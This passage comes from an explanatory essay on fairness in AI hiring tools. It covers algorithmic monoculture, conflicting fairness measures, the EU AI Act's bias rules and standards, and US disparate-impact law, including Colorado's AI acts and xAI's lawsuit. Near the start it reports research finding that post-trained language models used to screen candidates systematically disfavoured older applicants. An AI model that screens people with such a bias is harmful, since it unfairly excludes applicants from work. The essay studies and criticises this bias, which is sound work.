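Most of that increase came from better selection. Candidates' qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' decisions and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. As models get better at recognising the stronger candidate, they more often reject the same weaker candidates. Suppose ten models each pick the stronger of two candidates 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. About 5% of the weaker candidates would then be rejected by at least nine of them. If each model were 80% accurate, the figure would rise to 38%, even though the models share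 no bias.

A high exclusion rate therefore does not prove unfairness. The differences between groups are more worrying, because each candidate's qualifications were the same in all eight versions. With the post-trained models, 20.1% of older candidates faced systemic exclusion, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The rates for specific combinations of race, sex and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

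The developer of one model, Olmo, had published versions from several stages of post-training, so the researchers could look for the source of the age bias. It came mainly from the stage in which the model learns to imitate selected examples. That stage also did the most to improve the model's judgement of qualifications, so a developer could not simply skip it to remove the bias.

The experiment has several limits. It tested only models that anyone can download and run on a single chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently. The profiles were synthetic and contained less detail than a real CV. All the models received the same instructions, whereas employers write their own. The "excluded" candidates had lost to the same rival each time, which is much narrower than failing to find work across a whole job market.

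Even so, most of these models leaned the same way on age, whereas Kline's team found that discrimination among employers was concentrated in certain firms. An older applicant who failed with one model would have gained less by trying an employer that used another.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

Monoculture can also hurt the firms themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm.

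Two firms have one vacancy each, and three people apply. Hiring Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 5 and Cal is worth nothing. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks the three correctly 40% of the time, swaps Ana and Ben 30% of the time, and swaps Ben and Cal 30% of the time. Both firms can instead use an algorithm that ranks everyone correctly 50% of the time and makes each of the two mistakes 25% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

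If both firms use the algorithm, they see the same ranking, and Cal gets a job whenever the algorithm swaps Ben and Cal, which happens 25% of the time. If both rely on their recruiters, Cal gets a job only when the first recruiter picks Ana (70%) and the second prefers Cal to Ben (30%), which happens 21% of the time. The two best candidates therefore both get jobs 79% of the time with the recruiters and 75% with the algorithm, although the algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter.

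Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| The algorithm | 7.19 | 6.88 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.88, although they would have got 6.98 if both had kept their recruiters. The same pattern occurs in road traffic, where a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

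The loss in this example is small, as it was in one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, where it was about 4%. They found other cases in which it could be much larger. They also found that sharing an algorithm does no harm under one standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The finding that sharing an algorithm can cause a loss matters mainly because it refutes the common assumption that a tool which improves each firm's decisions must also improve the market's.

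### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan has since become one of the main sceptics about the dangers of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs is usually limited. If 100 people apply for 60 jobs, 40 will go without, whether or not the firms share a model. When the first firm hires the top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. A shared model need not change the number of people left without a job, though it may change who they are.

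This is a good objection to the ten-employer example, which assumes every employer can interview anyone above a cut-off. The objection is weaker outside hiring. A bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard, so a refusal at one bank doesn't create an extra loan at another. A benefits office should pay everyone who meets the conditions. In both cases, a shared fault can increase the number of people who get nothing.

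Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm does not always make a whole group more likely to lose out. If every available algorithm were extremely biased against one group or another, relying on a single one would shut some group out completely, while a mixture might leave every group with some jobs. If no algorithm were that biased, a single one could not shut out a whole group, but a mixture still might by accident. In the age bias that Bone and colleagues found, however, most of the models disfavoured the same group, so a mixture of them would have given older applicants little protection.

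Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year, since a decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work. That may be true for many applicants, but those marked down for their age or a past career break cannot change either, so they could still be rejected repeatedly.

Successful applicants can benefit when firms share a model. If the firms want the same people, those people receive several offers and can choose the job they like best. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job and applicants could choose between offers. Those who found work got jobs they liked more when all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with the time and money to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job when firms shared a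 model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked applicants at random.

The firms did less well in that simulation. With one shared model, the applicants whom human raters considered best were less likely to find work than when firms used different models. But the firms did best when each used a recent, more accurate model, even though those models had more in common than randomly selected models did.

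A shared fault may also be easier to find and repair, because when firms all use one algorithm, an investigator can trace a pattern of rejections directly to its ranking, whereas with many algorithms the result depends on all of them and on the order in which firms hire. But someone must be able to inspect the shared system, and the fault affects everyone until they find it.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it leads to a lack of experimentation. They simulated 1,000 people who chose in turn between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. A good option that starts badly may never get another chance if everyone sees the same record, but some group is more likely to keep trying it if groups keep separate records. In the simulation, sharing information made people more likely to misidentify the better option.

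The same could happen with career breaks. If every employer uses a model that avoids applicants who have had one, no employer will learn how well those applicants perform. A shared model could deliberately select some candidates whose performance is hard to predict. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of one large company's hiring data in which an algorithm of this kind chose a more diverse group. But each employer has a reason to leave the experiment to others, because it bears the cost of a bad hire while all employers benefit from what is learned.

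### Making models differ

A developer that supplies many employers could try to give them models that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far this is possible with a single set of training data, and finds that it depends on why a model fails.

A model sometimes misjudges a person because of random choices in training, such as its starting values. Retraining it with different random choices may then give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some kinds of training, the chance that every version misjudges the same person falls quickly as the number of versions grows.

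Retraining does not help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants comes from an unusual background, and the developer has records of 1,000 qualified applicants. There is a 37% chance that none of those applicants comes from that background, and every model trained on the records may then reject such people. With 5,000 records, the chance of having no such applicant falls to 0.7%.

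The firm with the hiring tool never saw how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so more records of the same kind would not be enough. Ten different models trained on its files would all lack that information.

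## Which measure of fairness applies, and who chooses it

Even an employer that knew how well every applicant would do the job, including those it turned away, would have to decide what a fair hiring tool should make equal between groups. The tool could equalise the share of people it selects, the share of good applicants it finds, or how often its recommendations prove right. Mathematical results from 2016 and 2017 show that a tool can rarely equalise all three. In the European Union (EU), the company that develops the tool largely decides which to equalise.

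### Four measures

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains the options using a hiring tool and applicants who wear either blue or red shoes. Each group has 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the blue group and 20 in the red group. If the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, it selects 45 blue applicants (40 qualified and 5 not) and 24 red ones (16 qualified and 8 not).

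An auditor can sort the people in each group into four categories. True positives (TP) are qualified people the tool selects, and false negatives (FN) are qualified people it rejects. False positives (FP) are unqualified people it selects, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified people it rejects. Under each measure in the table, the tool is fair if the measure has the same value for both groups.

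| What should be equal | Formula | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate ("demographic parity") | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 45 of 100 = 45% | 24 of 100 = 24% |
| True-positive rate ("equal opportunity") | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate ("predictive equality") | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Reliability of a positive result ("predictive parity") | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 40 of 45 = 89% | 16 of 24 = 67% |

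The tool is perfectly fair by both error rates but clearly unfair by the other two measures. A qualified applicant may care most about the true-positive rate, the chance that someone who deserves an interview gets one, which is 80% for both groups. A recruiter may care more about reliability, because one in nine recommendations of blue applicants is wrong, compared with one in three for red applicants.

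The selection rate is the only one of these measures that can be calculated without knowing who is qualified. That makes it practical in hiring, where firms rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. New York City's hiring audits use it in the form of an impact ratio. But an employer can equalize selection rates and still treat one group unfairly. For example, it could interview the 30 best blue applicants and 30 red applicants drawn at random. The selection rates would match, yet only about six of the red interviewees would be qualified, and about 14 qualified red applicants would be passed over by chance. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) criticizes New York's rule on the same grounds, because a system may pass it while discriminating in other ways.

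### Why the measures conflict

The reliability of a recommendation depends on the group's base rate as well as on the tool:

odds that a selected person is qualified = odds that any applicant is qualified × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so being selected multiplies the odds that an applicant is qualified by 8. Half of the blue applicants are qualified, so their odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8 to 1, which means 89% of those selected are qualified. One in five red applicants is qualified, so their odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 2 to 1, or 67%.

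To make red recommendations as reliable as blue ones while still finding 16 qualified people, the tool would have to pass only two unqualified red applicants instead of eight. Their false-positive rate would then be 2.5%, against 10% for blue applicants. The developer could also make the recommendations equally reliable by making the tool worse for the blue group, so that it passed 20 unqualified blue applicants instead of five. Either way, the false-positive rates would no longer match.

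Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that measures of fairness for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend cannot all hold when reoffending is more common in one group than in another. This conflict was central to the dispute over one such tool, COMPAS. As *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. The tool's critics and defenders could both be right, by different measures, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

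*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It sets three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people who score 30% in each group should turn out to be qualified. If this fails, anyone using the scores has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The second is that qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people should too.

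The shoe example is enough to show why these conditions clash. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it:

blue: 50x + 50y = 50

red: 20x + 80y = 20

Dividing the first line by 50 and the second by 20 gives x + y = 1 and x + 4y = 1. Both can be true only if y is 0 and x is 1, so the tool must make no mistakes, giving every qualified person a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

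All three conditions can also be met if the groups have equal base rates. With 50 qualified people in each group, the two equations would be identical, and even a useless tool that gave everyone a score of 50% would meet the conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions.

A yes-or-no tool can come slightly closer to meeting all the measures at once. If it selected 80% of qualified applicants and no unqualified ones, it would select 40 blue and 16 red people, with equal error rates and equally reliable recommendations for both groups. But its rejections would be less reliable for blue applicants, because 10 of the 60 rejected would be qualified (17%), compared with 4 of the 84 rejected red applicants (5%). The tool would therefore fail calibration, which applies to low scores as well as high ones.

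Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with the other measures. Even a perfect tool would select 50 blue applicants and 20 red ones. To select 30 of each, the employer would have to reject 20 qualified blue applicants and accept 10 unqualified red ones.

The conflict can be small in practice. If 40 red applicants were qualified instead of 20, the original tool's recommendations would be right 84% of the time for red applicants, close to the 89% for blue. If the base rates stayed the same but a much better tool found 95% of qualified applicants and wrongly passed 1% of the rest, its recommendations would be right 96% of the time for red applicants and 99% for blue. In either case, a regulator who allowed a five-point gap could accept the tool on every measure except selection rates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in general, a tool can nearly meet all three of their conditions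 only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Going back to human recruiters would not avoid the problem, because the proof applies to any way of assigning scores. But the proof takes the base rates as given. In the criminal cases, a "positive" is someone the police arrest again, and in the career-break example it is someone the old managers chose to hire. Three of the four measures depend on who counts as qualified, so someone who holds the norm view would first ask who decided that only 20 red applicants were, and only then argue about error rates.

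Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any one condition, but each of the three views of bias tends to lead to a different one. Someone who thinks that people with the same score deserve the same treatment will want scores to be equally reliable. Someone who sees bias as a tool's mistakes will look first at error rates, and someone who distrusts the records behind both measures may prefer to compare selection rates.

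An employer can also end up with no consistent measure of fairness, because many hiring systems combine parts from several companies. Suppose one company's tool forwards the 40 best applicants from each group, which gives equal selection rates. All 40 of the forwarded blue applicants are qualified, but only 20 of the 40 red ones are. A second company's tool then selects 80% of the qualified applicants it receives and 10% of the unqualified ones, which gives equal error rates. The final selection is 32 blue applicants and 18 red ones. Across both stages, the system has selected 64% of the qualified blue applicants and 80% of the qualified red ones. It fails all four measures, although each company could truthfully call its own part fair. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends that employers, vendors and auditors record which measure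 each part uses and test the whole system.

### What Article 10 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main uses that count as high-risk, including many in employment, credit, education and welfare. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", roughly the developer.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which covers bias, is mainly about data. Providers need procedures that cover where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assume the data measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Early drafts lacked that qualification (*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, 2025). The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the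 system, so a developer could not simply assume that American CVs are suitable for a tool it sells in Finland.

Providers must examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. A separate rule covers the sensitive data they may need for this. If a system involves no training, Article 10 applies only to the data used to test it.

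For the hiring tool, the duty to set out assumptions could be the most useful part of Article 10. The developer would have to state the previously unwritten assumption that past managers' decisions are a measure of the ability to do the job. The article also stresses biases that arise when a system's results influence its later inputs. If the tool never lets anyone with a career break reach an interview, the hiring records will show no successful candidates with a break, and the developer may train the next version on those records.

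But Article 10 does not specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), this leaves the choice to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to the interpretation of discrimination law. EU law on indirect discrimination doesn't set a numerical threshold either, since it refers only to "a particular disadvantage".

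### The draft standard on bias

The EU often leaves such technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised standards body to write one, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but the law presumes that those that follow it meet the requirements it covers. A standard on bias could therefore settle much of what Article 10 means in practice.

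The first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing it at the Commission's request, and public comment opened in October. Trade unions proposed more guidance on reducing bias when an earlier version circulated in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

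Napolitano reports that the draft acknowledges the conflict between measures and leaves the provider to resolve it. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses a measure and justifies the choice. Before testing, it also sets its tolerances (the size of error or gap it will accept). The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

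Fixing tolerances in advance prevents developers from setting them to suit the results. Otherwise, a developer who saw that recommendations were right 89% of the time for one group and 67% for the other could declare a gap of 25 points acceptable. The rule is less effective at preventing developers from choosing a convenient measure, because they will usually have tried the tool many times before the formal test and may know that it does well on error rates and badly on selection rates.

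The draft also places the burden of proof on the provider, because a test has to show that a system is acceptable. This matters most for small groups. If a tool finds 16 of 20 qualified red applicants, its true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. This uncertainty would help the provider if the rule presumed the tool was fair, but under the draft the provider would presumably need to test more people.

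Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends that they test its real-world effects. This difference matters a lot for the hiring tool, because its developer can test the scores, while much of the damage came from the employer's cut-off. Career breaks are also missing from the Charter's list, so the developer would examine them only if it realised that they can act as a proxy for sex.

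According to the official description in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German standards institute, the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". There is a technical reason to separate wanted from unwanted bias. Barr and colleagues explain that international standards define bias as any systematic difference in treatment, and a tool that could not treat qualified and unqualified people differently would be pointless. But the wording could cause trouble because it appears to let the companies' own specification help determine which differences count as a problem. The Charter's categories limit that freedom, but only for the groups they name.

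### Developers who assess themselves

For most high-risk systems, no outsider has to check the provider's choices before the system goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of the systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including those for hiring, credit and benefits, use "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure, in which the provider verifies its own quality management, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that it designed and built the system as documented. A provider may also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk.

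The rules for biometric systems, such as face recognition, are stricter. Developers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to certify products. AI in products such as lifts and toys follows the existing procedures for those products, which sometimes involve a notified body too.

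The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other systems in Annex III, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources. That evidence does not exist yet because the rules for these systems have not taken effect.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), changed the timetable shortly before the deadline. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), legislators widely accepted that companies could not comply with requirements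 whose standards were unfinished.

The delay can affect which systems are covered long after December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that an Annex III system already on the market before then will come under the rules only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool released in November 2027 for years without its developer having to meet Article 10, though discrimination law would still apply. This gives companies some reason to release such tools before the deadline.

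### Who should choose

Much of the case for leaving the choice to providers comes from Barr and colleagues, who argue that no single measure suits every use and offer developers a flowchart, based on 12 criteria, for picking one. Suppose, for example, that the tool diagnosed a disease and the 50 blue and 20 red people were patients who had it. A law requiring equal selection rates would force doctors to miss sick blue patients or treat healthy red ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider equal overall rates often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment, though they accept that they are sometimes a central goal or a legal requirement.

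If the law set one measure of fairness for every high-risk system, that measure would therefore sometimes be wrong. Barr and colleagues think the Act deliberately leaves out detail, since a broad law can stay flexible while more specific standards give practical guidance. Evidence that the same model can be fair in recruitment and unfair in medicine also favours leaving the choice of measure to people close to each use.

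It is less clear that the provider is closest to it. The maker of a general-purpose model does not control what others build with it, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* argues that the maker's responsibility for later unfairness is mostly indirect. A company that turns the model into a hiring tool knows the intended use, but one such vendor served 156 employers, and the balance between the measures depends on each employer's applicants. Providers also sell to employers, not applicants, so a provider that wants to please its customers has a reason to choose reliability.

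People affected by a provider's choice of fairness measure are unlikely to know about it. Napolitano points out that EU law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but no right to learn in advance which measure a provider chose, why, and what gaps it considers acceptable. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Someone outside has to suspect a problem and investigate it, as the campaign group Global Witness did with job advertisements on Facebook. It found that in France the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that the system was discriminatory.

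Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its system aims to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. That defence relies on a particular measure of fairness. A system could predict interest accurately for women and men overall and still give low scores to women who do want to be mechanics. Kleinberg and colleagues use online advertising as one of their examples, and their condition for positive cases would require women who want to see an advertisement to score as highly, on average, as men who do. Meta chose the measure, and the women who never saw the mechanics' jobs had no way of knowing that it had.

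Standards only partly answer this objection, because private organisations write them. The European Commission (2025) stated in a letter about the AI standards that it is not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce and can only review a standard once it is drafted. After an NGO complained, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. In the decision, dated 25 November, the Ombudsman described the Commission's review as meaningful and noted its efforts to involve civil society, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

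Developers' expertise is a better reason to let them choose the measure of fairness than to let them decide how much less reliable a system may acceptably be for one group than for another. A developer who knows that a missed diagnosis is worse than a false alarm has a good reason to compare true-positive rates across groups. But knowing the product does not tell the developer how large a gap is acceptable, and the people who would bear the errors have at least as good a claim to be heard on that.

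*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* proposes that vendors disclose, when they sign a contract, which definition of fairness their tools use and which others it conflicts with. This would be a modest remedy, since vendors could still choose the definition. It would help employers and auditors compare tools, but a rejected applicant would still not know what to challenge unless employers or auditors passed the information on.

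## Whether the law should act on unequal results without intent

If the law treats a large gap in results as a problem in itself, a rejected applicant may have a legal claim without ever learning which measure of fairness the developer chose. American law has treated such gaps this way in employment since *Griggs* in 1971, and the dispute over applying that idea to AI has gone furthest in the United States.

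Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, a disparate-impact claim has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice has much worse results for a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap that the employer refused to adopt. For the hiring tool, the interview rates of 28% and 36% would support only the first step, but the firm could not establish its defence from its records.

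In a joint statement published by the Justice Department in April 2024, nine federal agencies said that existing laws of this kind apply to automated systems as they do to any other practice. The statement created no new duties but listed what the agencies had already done. The CFPB had told lenders that using a complex model does not excuse them from giving accurate, specific reasons for a refusal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had explained how hiring software can break the law through disparate impact. The Justice Department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening software.

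These laws mostly work after the harm, and only if somebody notices a pattern. Colorado tried to make companies look for the pattern first.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments covering a system's purpose, data and risks. A developer that learned its system had probably caused such discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

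An employer using the hiring tool would therefore have had to ask whether marking down career breaks put women at a disadvantage, even if no applicant had complained. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, writing that discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". The legislature later postponed the act to 30 June 2026.

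On 9 April 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok model, asked a federal court to block the act. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

### The free-speech argument

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes the free-speech case in four steps.

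1. Building a model is a form of expression, like designing a video game or a social-media feed, because the company chooses the data and the tuning to suit its own values. Users also have a right to receive what the model writes.
2. A developer could comply with the act only by changing that expression, for example by rebalancing the training data or restricting some answers.
3. The act singles out certain content and viewpoints. A model that helps with protein folding carries no such duty, while the same model does if an employer uses it on applicants. The act also exempts systems used only to expand a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".
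4. The state must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means. xAI argues that Colorado fails because other laws already forbid intentional discrimination, and because the state could test models itself and publish the results.

Colorado had not answered in court by mid-November 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Its most obvious reply would be that the act regulated decisions rather than opinions. A manager who writes "don't hire her, she has small children" is also using words, but employment law does not protect the resulting rejection.

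That reply works better for deployers than for developers. xAI is only a developer under the act, and a duty to prevent biased decisions by its customers does affect how it builds the model. The complaint is also right that the act was too broad. It covered any content used as a basis for a decision, which could include a spreadsheet listing applicants' names, law schools and grades.

xAI objects separately to the disclosure duties, on the ground that they force it to take sides in a debate about what counts as discrimination. It has made little headway with a similar argument elsewhere. A court refused to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose information about training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. But information about data is less contentious than a company's account of its own discrimination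 risks, so the Colorado court could decide differently.

### The equal-protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. The federal government and xAI argue that a law against unequal results breaks this rule indirectly. They say companies that fear liability for gaps between groups will close them the easiest way, by adjusting results according to race or sex, and that a state that pushes companies into this is discriminating through them. In its complaint, which the Clearinghouse quotes, the government predicts that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

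xAI argues that the exemption for diversity makes the problem worse, because a developer that favours some groups to redress past discrimination escapes the duty of care, while one that ignores race must pay for assessments and risk penalties. The Justice Department (2026) made the same complaint when it announced its intervention. xAI adds that the legislature made no findings about the discrimination it wanted to redress and set no point at which the redress would be complete.

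The act's definition covered only *unlawful* impact, and a gap that an employer can justify is not unlawful under Title VII, so the act was narrower than the ban on "raw statistical imbalances" that xAI describes. The exemption for expanding an applicant pool could mean only advertising at more colleges, which takes a job from nobody. But its language was loose enough to permit more, and xAI is right that the act defined neither "diversity" nor "historical discrimination".

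The weakest step in the argument is the claim that closing a gap requires adjusting results by group. The firm with the hiring tool could instead stop counting career breaks against anyone. If the women and men who applied were otherwise alike, about 32% of each would get an interview, and nobody would gain or lose points for their sex.

A strict advocate of equal treatment may object even to this, since the firm would have changed its rule because of how women fared. Justice Scalia objected in *Ricci* to decisions made because of racial outcomes, and his complaint covers both adding points and dropping a pointless requirement. The majority was more permissive. It accepted that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity, but objected to throwing out the results once people had taken it. On that reasoning, a developer has more freedom to correct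 a tool before anyone uses it than an employer has afterwards, which is an argument for assessing tools early.

### What Colorado kept

Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on it. Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the two acts and draws on Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* and a summary by EPIC, a privacy group.

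| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Deployer's risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Yes | Yes, simplified |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes |
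| Ways to challenge a decision | Yes | Correction of wrong data, and human review in some cases |

Under the new act, a woman rejected by the hiring tool would learn what role the software played in the decision. She could correct a wrong date in her record and might get a person to review her application. But if her record accurately shows a three-year break, she would have nothing to correct. Her notice would also cover only her own case. The gap between 28% and 36% appears only when someone adds up everyone's results, which the act no longer requires.

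The new act may still encourage testing through its rules on liability. If someone wins a claim under an existing discrimination law, the developer and deployer are each liable for their own share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. A developer is liable when a customer used the tool as intended. Goodwin expects companies to keep testing their systems to show that they took care. This incentive depends on applicants bringing claims. The new act gives them no right to sue under it, and the attorney general must usually allow a company 60 days to fix a violation.

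In their summaries of the act, Goodwin stresses that it removes exemptions for banks and narrows those for health care, while EPIC complains that many industries likely to use such systems remain exempt.

Nobody can yet enforce either version. On 27 April, with the agreement of all sides, a judge barred the attorney general from acting on any violation of the original act or its replacement that occurs before, or within 14 days after, a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI has to file that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Business groups then asked for changes and more time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The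 new act could therefore take effect in January with no one able to enforce it. EPIC thinks the repeal may also have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

### The federal government changes sides

The federal agencies had by then largely abandoned the position they took in 2024. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement and to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The CFPB ended this liability for credit in April 2026, in a rule described in Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced that it would also stop bringing disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, the housing and justice departments have also moved away from such claims.

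*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues against liability for unequal results without intent. Almost every practice affects some groups differently, it says, so officials can accuse nearly anyone and choose their targets for political reasons. It also argues that companies balance their results by race to protect themselves from accusations. The FTC considers the liability unnecessary because courts have long experience of spotting when a company's neutral explanation is a cover for discrimination. It criticises the statistics too. When officials have no record of people's race, they have sometimes guessed it from surnames and addresses, a method that critics say has high error rates for minorities.

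Much of this argument comes from opinions that did not prevail, notably the dissents of Justices Thomas and Alito in a 2015 housing case. The majority upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required the person suing to identify a policy that caused the gap in results. This requirement does not remove officials' discretion, but it excludes many of the accusations that worry the FTC.

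The argument about hidden motives is weak when the decision comes from a trained model. The developer of the hiring tool honestly wanted to predict whom the firm would hire, so a court has no false explanation to expose. Even a firm that discovered the gap and kept the tool would probably not have discriminated intentionally. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a rule is intentional sex discrimination only if its makers chose it because of its harm to women, not in spite of it. Without disparate-impact law, the gap would probably be legal even if career breaks predicted good work very poorly. Opponents of that law can accept this result because they don't consider an unintended difference discrimination.

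Federal agencies have retreated from enforcement, but Title VII still forbids unjustified disparate impact, and neither an agency nor the president can repeal it, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. Workers can still sue, but they have to find the pattern of unequal results and pay for the statistical analysis without federal help.

### Neutrality as a government norm

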